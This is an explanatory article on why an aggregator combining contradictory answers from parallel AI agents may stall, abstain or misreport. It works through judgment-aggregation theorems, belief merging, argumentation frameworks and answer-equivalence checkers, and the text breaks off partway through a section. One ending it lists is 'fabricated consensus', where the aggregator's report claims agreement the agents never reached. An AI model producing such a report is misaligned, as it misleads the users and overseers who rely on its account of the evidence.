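# How an aggregator fails when parallel AI agents contradict each other, and why it may never return an answer

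## How parallel agents and an aggregator produce one answer

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. An agent is a language model working on a task, often with tools such as web search. A single agent makes mistakes, so many systems run several agents on the same question at once, and an aggregator, usually another language model, combines their replies. Developers use this arrangement for mathematics, research questions, programming and grading other models' work.

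The agents' replies may contradict each other, but the aggregator still has to return one output. If its instructions let it state only what is logically consistent, or only what the agents agree on, it may have nothing to state. It may then keep reasoning until it reaches its time or text limit, or stop without returning an answer.

### From one question to one output

The system starts by copying the question to every agent. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent's input as a shared context plus a context of its own, either of which may be empty. In the simplest workflow, every agent gets the same mathematics or coding problem and nothing else, so their replies differ only by chance. In longer tasks, the agents start from the same query, but each builds up its own history of searches and intermediate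 results. A system can also split the task and give every agent a different piece, in which case the replies can contradict each other only where the pieces overlap.

The agents work without seeing each other. Each returns a final answer and often a reasoning trace, the text it wrote while working towards that answer. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) compares two policies for when to stop waiting for answers. The system can take the first answer to arrive and stop the other agents, or it can wait for a set number of answers and have a manager model combine them. Under the first policy, the system never detects a contradiction because it reads only one answer.

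If the system does wait, it usually joins the replies end to end in a fixed order and adds an instruction. The aggregator therefore reads several incompatible arguments as one long document. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents this step as a function f(O, q), which takes the set of replies O = {o₁, …, o_N} and the question q and returns one output. What happens to a contradiction depends on f, which the notation leaves unspecified.

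### Counting, selecting and writing

The simplest f is a vote, which returns the most frequent final answer. *KARL* (2026) points out that voting suits questions whose answers fall into clear classes, such as a name or a number. A weighted version gives some replies more influence according to a score. Voting doesn't examine the contradiction between answers, and it discards the reasoning traces along with every losing answer. Yang and colleagues focus on cases where this does damage because several agents repeat the same error and a minority trace contains the correct argument. If the vote ties, the system needs another rule, such as a random draw.

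An aggregator can select one agent's reply and return it unchanged. A judge model might compare the replies in pairs, or a scoring model might rate each one separately. The output is as consistent as the chosen reply, because any replies that contradict it are discarded. But a judge can prefer a reply without establishing that it is correct.

The remaining option is for the aggregator to read all the agents' answers and write its own, which may match none of them. *HeavySkill* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, which warns the aggregator that the correct answer may come from very few of the agents, or from none. Only with this option can the aggregator tell the user that the agents disagreed and about what. It can also reconcile the answers properly, or obscure the disagreement.

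*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026) compared all three methods on 42 tasks, using a team of three different models and a single model as the baseline. Selection by a judge panel had a win rate of 0.810 against the baseline, voting 0.496 and a newly written reply 0.179, where 0.5 means an even contest. When a separate pair of judges scored the replies, the order stayed the same but the gaps shrank, with win rates of 0.611, 0.506 and 0.312. One model wrote all the new replies using one synthesis method, so this is weak evidence against written aggregation in general, though it does suggest that blending replies can lose what was good in the best of them.

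Aggregators also fail for reasons other than contradiction between agents, and contradiction may not be the main cause. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) classifies by hand cases in which at least one agent was right and the aggregator still failed. One benchmark of hard search questions had 45 such cases. In 57.7% of them, the aggregator misread or ignored evidence it had already retrieved, and in 11.5%, plausible but wrong replies misled it. The samples are small, and the two categories must overlap in practice.

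Designers can also put a consensus rule in front of f, a condition that must hold before an answer counts as agreed. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a "strict consensus judge" returns "yes" only if all the answers are equivalent. If it returns "no", a moderator model must pick the most likely answer. The moderator is a fallback, a rule fixed in advance that produces an output when the normal procedure fails. Without it, the system would have no way to produce an answer after a "no".

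### Why several agents check the same proof

Proof checking shows why people accept these complications. A long proof can fail at a single step, and a model reading it once will often miss the error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, describe parallel checking as mainstream practice and cite systems that run 64 independent checks on every candidate proof. Their own method rejects a proof as soon as any check finds a flaw. This method improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting hardly helped. They attribute the difference to the low probability of finding an error. If most checks miss the flaw, a majority vote accepts the proof even when one check has found it.

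Different models can also catch different errors. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran an automated prover on an open problem about error-correcting codes and required all three verifier models to approve each claimed proof. In three of the twelve attempts that reached this stage, the Gemini verifier approved a proof that the GPT verifier rejected. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution all three times. However, no expert checked those three proofs, and a second run of Gemini might have raised the same objections as GPT, so this is at most weak evidence for mixing models.

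Each extra checker may also object to something harmless. Yang and colleagues write that language-model agents are not independent voters. If the checkers share training data and habits, adding more of them helps less than you would expect from their number.

Experts don't always agree about proofs either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators graded 48 competition solutions with planted errors on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave identical grades in 58% of cases and came within one point of each other in 85%.

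### Why copies of one model disagree

Agents running the same model on the same input can still disagree, partly because of sampling. The model draws each piece of text at random, and an early difference can change the rest of the argument. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 1.0, a judge model in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) was consistent with itself about 86% of the time.

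Some randomness remains even at a temperature of zero, which should remove it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the model version, set the temperature to zero and ran four judge models ten times on identical comparisons. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a verdict flip rate of 4.9% overall and around 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5's overall rate was only 0.13%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load, and this changes the output.

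Copies of the same model often agree. In Maryanskyy's experiment, independent judges rated all 756 comparisons involving a team of three Claude Opus copies as ties. Together with Ayyagari's figures, this suggests that identical agents disagree mostly on close calls. Agents that search for their own evidence may also disagree because they have read different things.

### Three checkers and two lemmas

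Suppose three agents check a proof that rests on two lemmas, or intermediate results. The proof is valid exactly when lemma 1 and lemma 2 both hold. The agents return these judgments:

| Agent | Lemma 1 holds? | Lemma 2 holds? | Proof valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

Every row follows the rule that connects the lemmas to the proof, so no agent has contradicted itself. B and C both reject the proof, but each accepts the lemma that the other rejects. Counting the votes column by column produces a contradiction, as the next section shows. The aggregator has only these three rows and no other information about which lemma, if either, is false.

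The set-up simplifies how some real checkers work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in which a model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. In one Olympiad proof, it rejected a lemma whose argument had silently replaced an earlier result, "the set never contains both a number and its negative", with the stronger claim "all nonzero members have the same sign". A further model call turns the error reports into a verdict, judging which reported errors are serious and which are only typos. The procedure runs several times in parallel, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

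### How a run can end

A run on the three checkers' judgments can end in five ways.

| Ending | What the user might receive |
|---|---|
| Right answer | A verdict that matches the proof's true status |
| Wrong answer | A verdict that does not |
| Fabricated consensus | "All three checkers found lemma 2 false", although A and C accepted it |
| Abstention | "The checkers disagree about both lemmas, so there is no verdict" |
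| Stall | Nothing, or a notice that time ran out |

The endings can overlap only when a report invents agreement but still gives the correct verdict. A system abstains when it decides to give no answer. For example, *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that outputs ABORT with a reason when too few agents support any verdict. In a stall, the system never makes that decision, and the disagreement stays unsettled until something cuts the run off.

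A stall can happen even when every component is working and every reply has arrived in readable form. It therefore also differs from a crash, in which a component stops working, and from a lost message, in which an agent's reply never arrives. Resending a lost message may repair the run, but resending the same three judgments leaves the aggregator with the same disagreement.

Real systems mix these cases up. In ten of the twelve verification events that Xu and colleagues recorded, one verifier produced an error or a reply that the software could not parse. The software stored each of these as a rejection. Approval had to be unanimous, so even a correct proof could not have passed in those ten events, and the operators saw what looked like ordinary rejections. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges the categories on purpose. Its failure model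 treats a server crash, a broken network and an agent that reasons forever as the same event. That makes sense for a protocol that only needs a rule for when to stop waiting, but it is less useful to an engineer trying to find out why no answer came.

### Safety and liveness

Distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines at once, has standard names for the two properties that can fail here. Safety means that the system never decides anything wrong, and liveness means that it eventually decides something. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) applies both to language-model agents, using the example of an automated financial planner. One safety property is that the planner never invests before it has calculated the risk, and one liveness property is that every user request eventually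 gets a response.

It is easy to guarantee that a system never gives a wrong answer, or that it always gives an answer, but hard to guarantee both. A proof checker can avoid wrong verdicts by never giving one, or always answer by approving every proof. Ruan and colleagues make the same point about groups of agents. Any agent could output its first attempt if there were no quality requirement, and the agents could deliberate indefinitely if they didn't have to terminate.

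A wrong verdict breaks safety. Fabricated consensus also breaks safety, even when the verdict is right, because the claim of agreement is false. A stall breaks liveness. Abstention satisfies both safety and liveness if "no verdict" counts as a response, but it fails if the designer also requires completeness, meaning a verdict on every question. No finite wait can prove a liveness failure, because an aggregator that has run for an hour might still answer in the next minute. Operators therefore set a time limit and treat reaching it as failure.

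### Competing names for the failure

Researchers have not settled on a name for a run that ends without an answer. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses "loss of liveness" and "stalled convergence". In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), twelve agents deliberated as a jury, and a run was recorded as a "hung jury" if no agent changed sides in three consecutive votes, which happened in 17 of 18 runs. This rule distinguished an impasse from running out of turns. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) lists "permanent disagreement on a question with a clear answer", and *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) uses "failure to commit" for a single agent that works through a task but never submits an answer.

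*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) uses "consensus deadlock" for a unanimity condition that stays false. But deadlock already has a narrower meaning in computing, where each process holds something another needs and none can proceed. *DPBench* (2026) tests language-model agents for this narrower kind of deadlock as they compete for shared resources. An aggregator facing contradictory replies, however, may hold everything it needs and still produce no answer. A workflow can also stall without deadlock. In an example from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), two models exchange medical diagnoses until they agree or reach a round limit. The workflow is deadlock-free by construction, but this does not guarantee that each model call will finish.

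## Why strict logical consistency can leave no admissible answer

In the proof example, agent A accepted both lemmas and the proof, B rejected lemma 2, and C rejected lemma 1. An aggregator that takes a majority vote on each question gets these verdicts:

| Statement | Accepted by | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 holds | A, B | Yes |
| Lemma 2 holds | A, C | Yes |
| The proof is valid | A | No |

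The verdicts contradict each other because the proof is valid exactly when both lemmas hold. Every agent was consistent and the aggregator counted correctly, but a different pair of agents accepted each lemma. Only A accepted both, so A was outvoted on the proof.

### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in a court where three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant's conduct breached it. If the judges split as the three agents do, the court finds that there was a valid contract and a breach, yet finds the defendant not liable. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. The political philosopher Philip Pettit extended it to any group that has to judge connected questions. Mongin explains in *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) that this general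 version is now known as the discursive dilemma.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the dilemma. They considered a group of at least two individuals and a list of propositions that includes at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". In the proof example, P is lemma 1, Q is lemma 2, and "P and Q" is the claim that the proof is valid. Each individual submits a judgment set, which contains the propositions that the individual accepts. An aggregation function takes these sets and returns one collective set. List and Pettit placed three conditions on the function and three on its output:

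| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The function accepts every possible combination of judgment sets, as long as each individual's set is complete, consistent and deductively closed |
| Anonymity | Swapping judgment sets between individuals does not change the result |
| Systematicity | The collective verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition |
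| Completeness | For every proposition, the output contains either it or its negation |
| Consistency | The output never contains both a proposition and its negation |
| Deductive closure | The output contains every proposition on the list that follows from the others it contains |

They proved that no aggregation function meets all six conditions.

Consistency is a weak condition here. The three majority verdicts satisfy it because none of them is the direct negation of another. Deductive closure requires the output to include everything its verdicts entail. The two lemmas entail that the proof is valid, so the output must contain "valid" as well as "invalid". An output is strictly consistent if it is both consistent and deductively closed.

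The three agents' judgments are enough to prove the theorem for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of supporters matters, and that the same number has the same effect for every proposition. "Lemma 1 holds", "lemma 2 holds" and "the proof is invalid" have two supporters each, so the function must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all of them, closure produces the contradiction just described. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, including "the proof is valid" and "lemma 1 is false". But a valid proof entails lemma 1, so this output is also contradictory. List and Pettit extend the argument to larger odd groups by adding pairs of agents in which one accepts everything and the other rejects everything. For even groups, they construct a tie over whether the proof is valid.

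The theorem applies to many rules besides majority voting. Unanimity and two-thirds rules satisfy all three conditions on the function, so each must return an output that is incomplete, inconsistent or not closed for some combination of replies. List and Pettit consider universal domain hard to dispute and anonymity compelling, but they concede that systematicity is demanding.

### How a higher threshold produces silence

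A designer can remove the contradiction by raising the threshold, for example so that the aggregator accepts a statement only if more than two thirds of the agents accept it. Exactly two thirds of the agents support each majority verdict on the proof, so none passes. The opposite verdicts have one supporter each and also fail. The set of accepted statements is then empty, which is consistent but leaves the user with no verdict on the proof.

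Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, worked out the necessary threshold for any list of propositions. Their result depends on minimal inconsistent sets. The statements in such a set cannot all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. Let n be the number of agents and z the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. A rule that accepts every statement with at least m supporters guarantees consistency if and only if

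m > n − n/z.

In the proof example, the largest minimal inconsistent set has three propositions: lemma 1 holds, lemma 2 holds, and the proof is invalid. So z is 3, and m must exceed two thirds of n. With three agents, this requires unanimity.

Counting rejections explains the formula. If more than two thirds of the agents accept each of three statements, fewer than a third reject each one, so there are fewer rejections than agents. At least one agent must then have accepted all three statements, which a consistent agent can't do. If exactly two thirds accept each statement, there are as many rejections as agents, so each agent can reject one statement and remain consistent. For example, A rejects "the proof is invalid", B rejects lemma 2 and C rejects lemma 1.

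The threshold rises with the number of lemmas. A proof that rests on ten lemmas has a minimal inconsistent set of eleven statements, so each statement needs more than 10/11 of the votes. A system with 64 checkers would need 59 of them to agree, and a system with eleven or fewer would need all of them.

Even when some statements pass, the aggregator may not reach the conclusion. Suppose five of nine agents accept both lemmas, two accept only lemma 1 and two accept only lemma 2. With a threshold of seven, both lemmas pass with seven votes each. But five agents call the proof valid and four call it invalid, so neither verdict reaches seven and the aggregator can't answer the user's question. Dietrich and List prove that when z is greater than 2, a single threshold for all statements guarantees deductive closure only if that threshold is unanimity. The aggregator could infer the missing conclusion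 from the lemmas, and List and Pettit show that the result would stay consistent. But it would then declare the proof valid on five votes, although each lemma needed seven.

Designers can also set different thresholds for different statements. Under Dietrich and List's inequalities, only one set of thresholds always gives a complete and consistent output for the proof example. The aggregator must accept a lemma or the proof only if every agent accepts it, and reject it if any agent rejects it. This gives each agent a veto, much like the pessimistic verification that Huang and colleagues tested. With the three checkers, the aggregator rejects both lemmas and the proof. This output is consistent, but no agent rejected both lemmas, and a majority accepted each one.

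Dietrich and List call a rule of the same kind "questionable" in their example of a government deciding whether to act against a country that may have weapons of mass destruction. A veto is easier to defend in proof checking, because one real error invalidates a proof, but it also means that a correct proof is rejected whenever a single checker raises a false alarm.

### What dropping completeness gains

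Dropping completeness, the obvious choice if silence is acceptable, gains little, as Dietrich and List (2006) show in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*. They kept universal domain, systematicity and deductive closure, and added a requirement that if all agents submit the same judgment set, the function returns it. For many lists of propositions, including two lemmas and their conjunction, the only functions that meet these conditions are oligarchies. An oligarchy fixes a group of agents in advance and accepts exactly what all its members accept. If the function must also treat all agents alike, the group must include everyone, which leaves only the unanimity rule.

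If A and B are the oligarchs, the aggregator accepts lemma 1 and reaches no verdict on anything else. If B and C are the oligarchs, it accepts that the proof is invalid but can't identify the faulty lemma. If all three are oligarchs, it accepts nothing. The result doesn't cover the veto rule, because that rule treats a statement differently from its negation, which systematicity forbids.

*A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences* (2006) also derives oligarchies when a group's choices must include their logical consequences. *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone* (Dietrich and List, 2007) requires only that outputs be consistent, not that they be complete or include all their logical consequences. It proves that if the propositions are even mildly connected, any function that is neutral between accepting and rejecting each proposition is a dictatorship, in which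 one agent decides everything. High thresholds avoid dictatorship only by giving up this neutrality, since they make acceptance harder than non-acceptance.

List and Pettit did not expect leaving questions undecided to work for many groups. They write that a group that could decide only when its members largely agreed would be "in a state of suspended animation".

### Why the aggregator cannot accept every reply

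The aggregator could instead reason from everything the agents wrote. In classical logic this is useless, because every statement follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion.

The pool contains "lemma 1 holds" from A and "lemma 1 is false" from C. From A's claim, it follows that either lemma 1 holds or the proof is valid. C's claim rules out the first option, so the proof must be valid. The same steps would prove any statement, including that two plus two is five or that the proof is invalid.

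Explosion also follows from the definition of entailment in Dietrich and List's work on quota rules. A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every case where all the statements are true. An inconsistent set has no such case, so no conclusion has a counterexample and the set entails every conclusion.

Paraconsistent logics block this inference, though Dietrich and List exclude them by an axiom in their work on incomplete judgments. An aggregator that used such a logic could hold both verdicts on lemma 1 without being able to prove every other statement. But it would no longer be strictly consistent, and it would still need a way to decide which verdict to give the user.

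Although strict consistency blocks a verdict on the proof, the aggregator can always abstain and report who accepted what. "A accepts lemma 1 and C rejects it" is a consistent statement because it describes the disagreement without taking a side.

### Voting on the lemmas or on the proof

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to vote on only some of the questions and infer the rest. In premise-based voting, the agents vote on the two lemmas. Both pass, so the aggregator declares the proof valid. In conclusion-based voting, the agents vote only on whether the proof is valid. It fails by two votes to one, so the aggregator gives the opposite answer.

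Mongin reports that the legal literature has not clearly settled this choice. Premise-based voting gives reasons along with the verdict, whereas a vote on the conclusion doesn't show which lemma failed. But premise-based voting can also reach a verdict that every voter rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees who vote on giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The purchase is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the purchase. Premise-based voting approves it anyway, because each premise gets two votes out of three. An aggregator checking three lemmas could likewise certify a proof that every agent had rejected.

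Sequential voting, which Dietrich and List also study, is more general. The aggregator takes the questions one at a time, and if its earlier verdicts already settle a question, it infers the answer instead of counting votes. With the three checkers, it ends up overruling the majority on whichever question comes last:

| Last question | Lemma 1 | Lemma 2 | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | Holds | Holds | Valid |
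| Does lemma 2 hold? | Holds | False | Invalid |
| Does lemma 1 hold? | False | Holds | Invalid |

The three rows are identical to the replies of A, B and C, so whoever sets the order of the questions chooses which agent wins. Dietrich and List call this path dependence and prove that a sequential rule avoids it only if the same thresholds would guarantee consistency and closure if all the questions were asked at once. For the proof example with a single threshold, this again requires unanimity.

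The fact that the proof rests on the lemmas may not be enough reason to settle them first. List and Pettit warn that nothing marks a proposition as a premise, and that people differ on which questions they find easier to answer. For example, an agent that finds a counterexample to the theorem being proved has good reason to reject the proof before it knows which lemma is false, and to work backwards to find the error.

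### Keeping as much as is consistent

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they combine conflicting databases. One approach is to look for maximal consistent subsets of the pooled statements. A consistent subset is maximal if adding any other statement from the pool would create a contradiction.

The three checkers' pool has four such subsets. Three are the checkers' own replies, and the fourth rejects both lemmas and the proof. A cautious aggregator accepts only statements that appear in every subset. These four have no statement in common, so it returns no verdict on either lemma or on the proof. A bolder aggregator could pick one subset, but the method gives no reason to prefer any of them.

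A cautious aggregator discards less when only some of the pooled statements are in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of four medical experts advising on vaccines for people over 65. Three say that vaccine A is effective and one says that it isn't, while their statements about the other vaccines are compatible. The maximal consistent subsets differ only on vaccine A, so the aggregator can still accept the statements about the other vaccines. But it reaches no verdict on A, despite the three-to-one support, because the method doesn't count how many experts made each statement.

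The aggregator's result also depends on how agents word their judgments. Suppose one agent accepts both lemmas and another says only that lemma 2 is false. If the first agent lists the lemmas as two statements, lemma 1 is in every subset. If it writes "both lemmas hold" as a single statement, the cautious aggregator drops lemma 1 along with lemma 2. A language model might phrase its judgment either way.

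Distance-based merging takes account of the number of supporters by looking for the consistent set of verdicts that would require the fewest changes to the agents' replies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for the three-judge court, which has the same pattern of votes, the majority verdicts would need only three changes but are inconsistent. Rejecting everything would need five changes, and adopting any one of the original replies would need four. The method therefore ends in a three-way tie between those replies and needs a separate rule to break it.

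### Arguments that attack each other

So far the aggregator has used only the agents' verdicts. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, developed a theory that uses arguments instead. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A set of arguments defends one of its members if it attacks every argument that attacks that member.

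The most cautious way to decide which arguments to accept is to compute the grounded set. The procedure starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds any arguments that these defend, and repeats until there is nothing more to add. If the only two arguments attack each other, the procedure has no argument to start from, so the grounded set is empty. This happens when A argues for lemma 2 and B argues against it. It also happens if the aggregator treats each complete reply as one argument, because each of the three replies contradicts the other two.

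A stable set is less cautious. Its members do not attack each other, and together they attack every argument outside the set. The three checkers' replies form three stable sets, each containing one reply, so the aggregator must still choose between A, B and C.

Other disputes have no stable set. Suppose argument X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. This could happen if each of three agents showed that another's source was out of date. A stable set can't contain two of these arguments, because one would attack the other. It can't contain only X either, because X doesn't attack Z, and the same reasoning rules out Y and Z on their own. The empty set attacks nothing, so it fails too. The same problem arises when any odd number of arguments each attack the next in a ring, if nothing outside the ring attacks them. With an even number, taking every second argument gives a stable set.

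Adding an argument can sometimes decide between competing explanations. Dstl's *dung framework*, a page from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, uses the example of wet grass. Either rain or a sprinkler could explain it, so there are two acceptable sets of arguments. Adding the argument that it is cloudy, and so the sprinkler is off, leaves only rain. Dstl points out that argumentation is about consistency rather than truth, so the remaining explanation could still be wrong.

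### When no next word is permitted

Verifiers can also block each other while a model is writing. Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Truth-Aware Decoding*, propose that before the model picks its next token, or piece of text, outside checkers remove the unacceptable ones. Their design uses a factual verifier, a mathematical reasoner and a monitor that compares new text with what came before. The permitted tokens are

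Γ(x, s) = ⋂ᵢ {w ∈ V : φᵢ(sᵢ, x, w) = true}.

Here x is the text so far, V is the vocabulary, sᵢ is the internal state of checker i, and φᵢ is its verdict on the token w. Alpay and Alakkad call Γ the joint constraint operator. It takes the intersection of the sets of tokens the checkers accept, so any one checker can exclude a token. The system then adds the most probable remaining token to the text.

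Suppose the text so far is "The proof is". If one checker accepts only "valid" and another accepts only "invalid", the intersection of their accepted tokens is empty. The paper gives two algorithms that handle this differently. The basic one stops and returns "The proof is" with no explanation. The other retrieves documents and updates the checkers, then returns ABSTAIN if this brings no improvement. It does the same when the permitted tokens have too little total probability. Each retry uses one of a fixed number of steps, so the algorithm can't retrieve forever. If both checkers also accepted "disputed", neither algorithm would need to stop there.

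Alpay and Alakkad prove that a sound checker, one that never lets an inconsistent continuation through, keeps the text consistent with the knowledge base. This guarantees safety but not liveness, because it also holds for a sentence that breaks off halfway and even for an empty text.

Alpay and Alakkad's result for several checkers assumes that each is also complete, meaning it accepts every truthful continuation. Such checkers could not block each other while a truthful continuation existed. Real checkers are unlikely to be complete, and Alpay and Alakkad prove that an incomplete one makes some truthful texts impossible to produce. They don't test the method on a real model. The improvement from 72% to 89% accuracy in their evaluation section comes from a worked numerical example, so it isn't evidence that the method works.

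### What the theorems leave open

Unlike a theorem prover, a language model stays consistent only as far as its prompt, its training or an outside checker makes it. Given the three replies, it could write that both lemmas hold and the proof is invalid, and then carry on. It could also read contradictory replies without drawing absurd conclusions from them, even though classical logic allows any conclusion to follow from a contradiction. The theorems apply to the rule a designer asks the model to follow and don't predict how well the model will follow it.

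Some aggregators also break the conditions for good reasons. Systematicity requires the verdict on lemma 2 to depend only on which agents accept lemma 2. An aggregator that reads the reasoning traces, finds an error in the argument for lemma 2 and sides with B violates this condition, but that seems justified if the error is real.

The theorems also don't show how often the problem occurs. Universal domain requires a function to handle every combination of replies, so a single bad combination is enough to prove impossibility. List and Pettit describe a class of combinations for which majority voting always gives consistent verdicts. The number of agents must be odd, and it must be possible to line them up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The middle agent is then in the majority on every proposition, so the collective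 verdicts are as consistent as that agent's own. A, B and C can't be lined up this way. Other groups of agents may be, but a designer can't count on it.

List and Pettit's theorem also concerns yes-or-no judgments, not probabilities. If the aggregator gives each agent's reply a one-third chance of being right, each lemma has a probability of two thirds and the proof has a probability of one third, which is coherent. The contradiction returns only if the aggregator rounds each probability to a yes or a no.

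Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, develop a method for language-model ensembles that uses probabilities throughout. A critic sets a target, and each agent moves towards it as far as its information allows. In one simulation, an agent with out-of-date knowledge converged almost perfectly on the closest belief it could represent, but its divergence from the critic's target was about a thousand times larger than its divergence from that belief. They conclude that the designer should give such an agent better information, since pressing it to agree would not help.

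Having no admissible answer is different from never stopping. A program can work out in a fraction of a second that no verdict on the three checkers' proof has more than two thirds of the votes, and report an abstention. The run stalls only if the system treats the empty result as unfinished work and keeps looking for a verdict that its rule excludes.

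## How agreement tests turn disagreement into no decision

The dilemma over the lemmas arises because the questions are logically connected. An aggregator with a consensus rule can also fail to reach a verdict on a single question, because it has to test whether the agents agree. It extracts a final answer from each reply, judges which answers are equivalent, counts the agents behind each answer and compares the count with the rule. Strict rules are common. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, reports that 20.6% of work has agents deliberate until they all give the same answer.

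Suppose four agents solve an equation whose solutions are 2 and 3:

| Agent | End of the reply |
|---|---|
| D | x = 2 or x = 3 |
| E | {2, 3} |
| F | x = 3 |
| G | The text breaks off before an answer |

D and E are right, F missed a solution and G ran out of space. If the test ignores G and detects that D's and E's answers mean the same thing, two out of three agents agree and their answer passes a majority rule. If the test counts G as a voter, only two out of four agree, which is not a majority. If it fails to match D's answer with E's, every answer has one vote.

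### Replies without a usable answer

Designers usually ask agents for a fixed format so that a program can find the answer. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the mathematics prompt asks for exactly one boxed answer with nothing after it. For multiple-choice questions, the extractor accepts a tagged letter, a boxed letter, a letter in brackets or a single letter at the end of the reply, and it counts the same letter as the same option in any of these formats. A stricter extractor would treat some of those replies as blank. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

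An agent's reply often contains no answer to extract. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that 46.3% of its debates contained at least one reply recorded as UNKNOWN. About 37% of these replies were blank, 53% contained reasoning but no final answer, and only 3% were explicit format failures, so a better parser would probably recover answers from few of them. On medical questions, an agent that gave no answer in one round gave none in the next 89.3% of the time.

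The designer has to decide whether a missing answer counts as a vote. If it does, one agent that returns nothing prevents unanimity. If it doesn't, two matching answers can pass as unanimous when the other three agents in a team of five return nothing. Requiring a minimum number of answers avoids the second problem but adds another way for the test to end without a decision.

### Equivalent answers that look different

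Software that compares answers often fails to recognize when two answers match. Most of the evidence comes from checkers that grade a model's answer against a reference answer, but an agreement test has to make the same kind of comparison between two agents' answers.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, then gave each original and its rewritten version to four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the pairs. Two of them were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the library's default configuration, which could accept an expression but reject it when a full stop was added. *TinyV* (2025) gives similar examples from a mathematics dataset, such as "f(x) = 2 x" against "f(x)=2x", or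 an interval that ends in "+∞" instead of "∞".

Another of Xin's checkers could not parse 12.7% of the pairs and gave no verdict on them, but it accepted all the others. If an agreement test records such a failure as "different", it counts a software fault as a disagreement between agents.

Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* reports that they recognise 86–93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

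A language model can act as the equivalence judge instead, and it misses fewer matches. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compares two judges on 50,000 cases in which the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged the answer correct. A rule-based judge agreed with Gemini in 22.2% of cases and a trained language-model judge in 78.7%. Some of Gemini's verdicts may be wrong, so the language-model judge's true miss rate could be lower than 21.3%.

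Even that miss rate matters when every agent has to match. Suppose the judge recognises a true match 78.7% of the time and its misses are independent. If three agents give the same answer and the test compares the second and third with the first, it finds unanimity 62% of the time (0.787²). With eight agents, it makes seven comparisons and finds unanimity 19% of the time. These figures are probably too pessimistic for copies of one model, which tend to format their answers alike. Xin's results also show that misses depend on the format, so they are unlikely to be independent.

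A judge can also find agreement where there is none. One of Xin's checkers treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. With several agents, the result can then depend on which answer the others are compared with. Suppose three agents answer 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002. Comparing the others with 10,001 gives a unanimous result, while comparing them with 10,000 gives two votes against one.

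### The strict judge and its moderator

Agent F agreed with D and E that 3 is a solution. Whether that counts as agreement depends on the equivalence judge's instructions. The strict consensus judge in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is a language model told to accept aliases, abbreviations, spelling variants and equivalent phrasing. It must not declare consensus if any answer names a different entity, date or number, or "only partially overlaps with another answer". If it finds consensus, it returns the shortest clean version of the shared answer.

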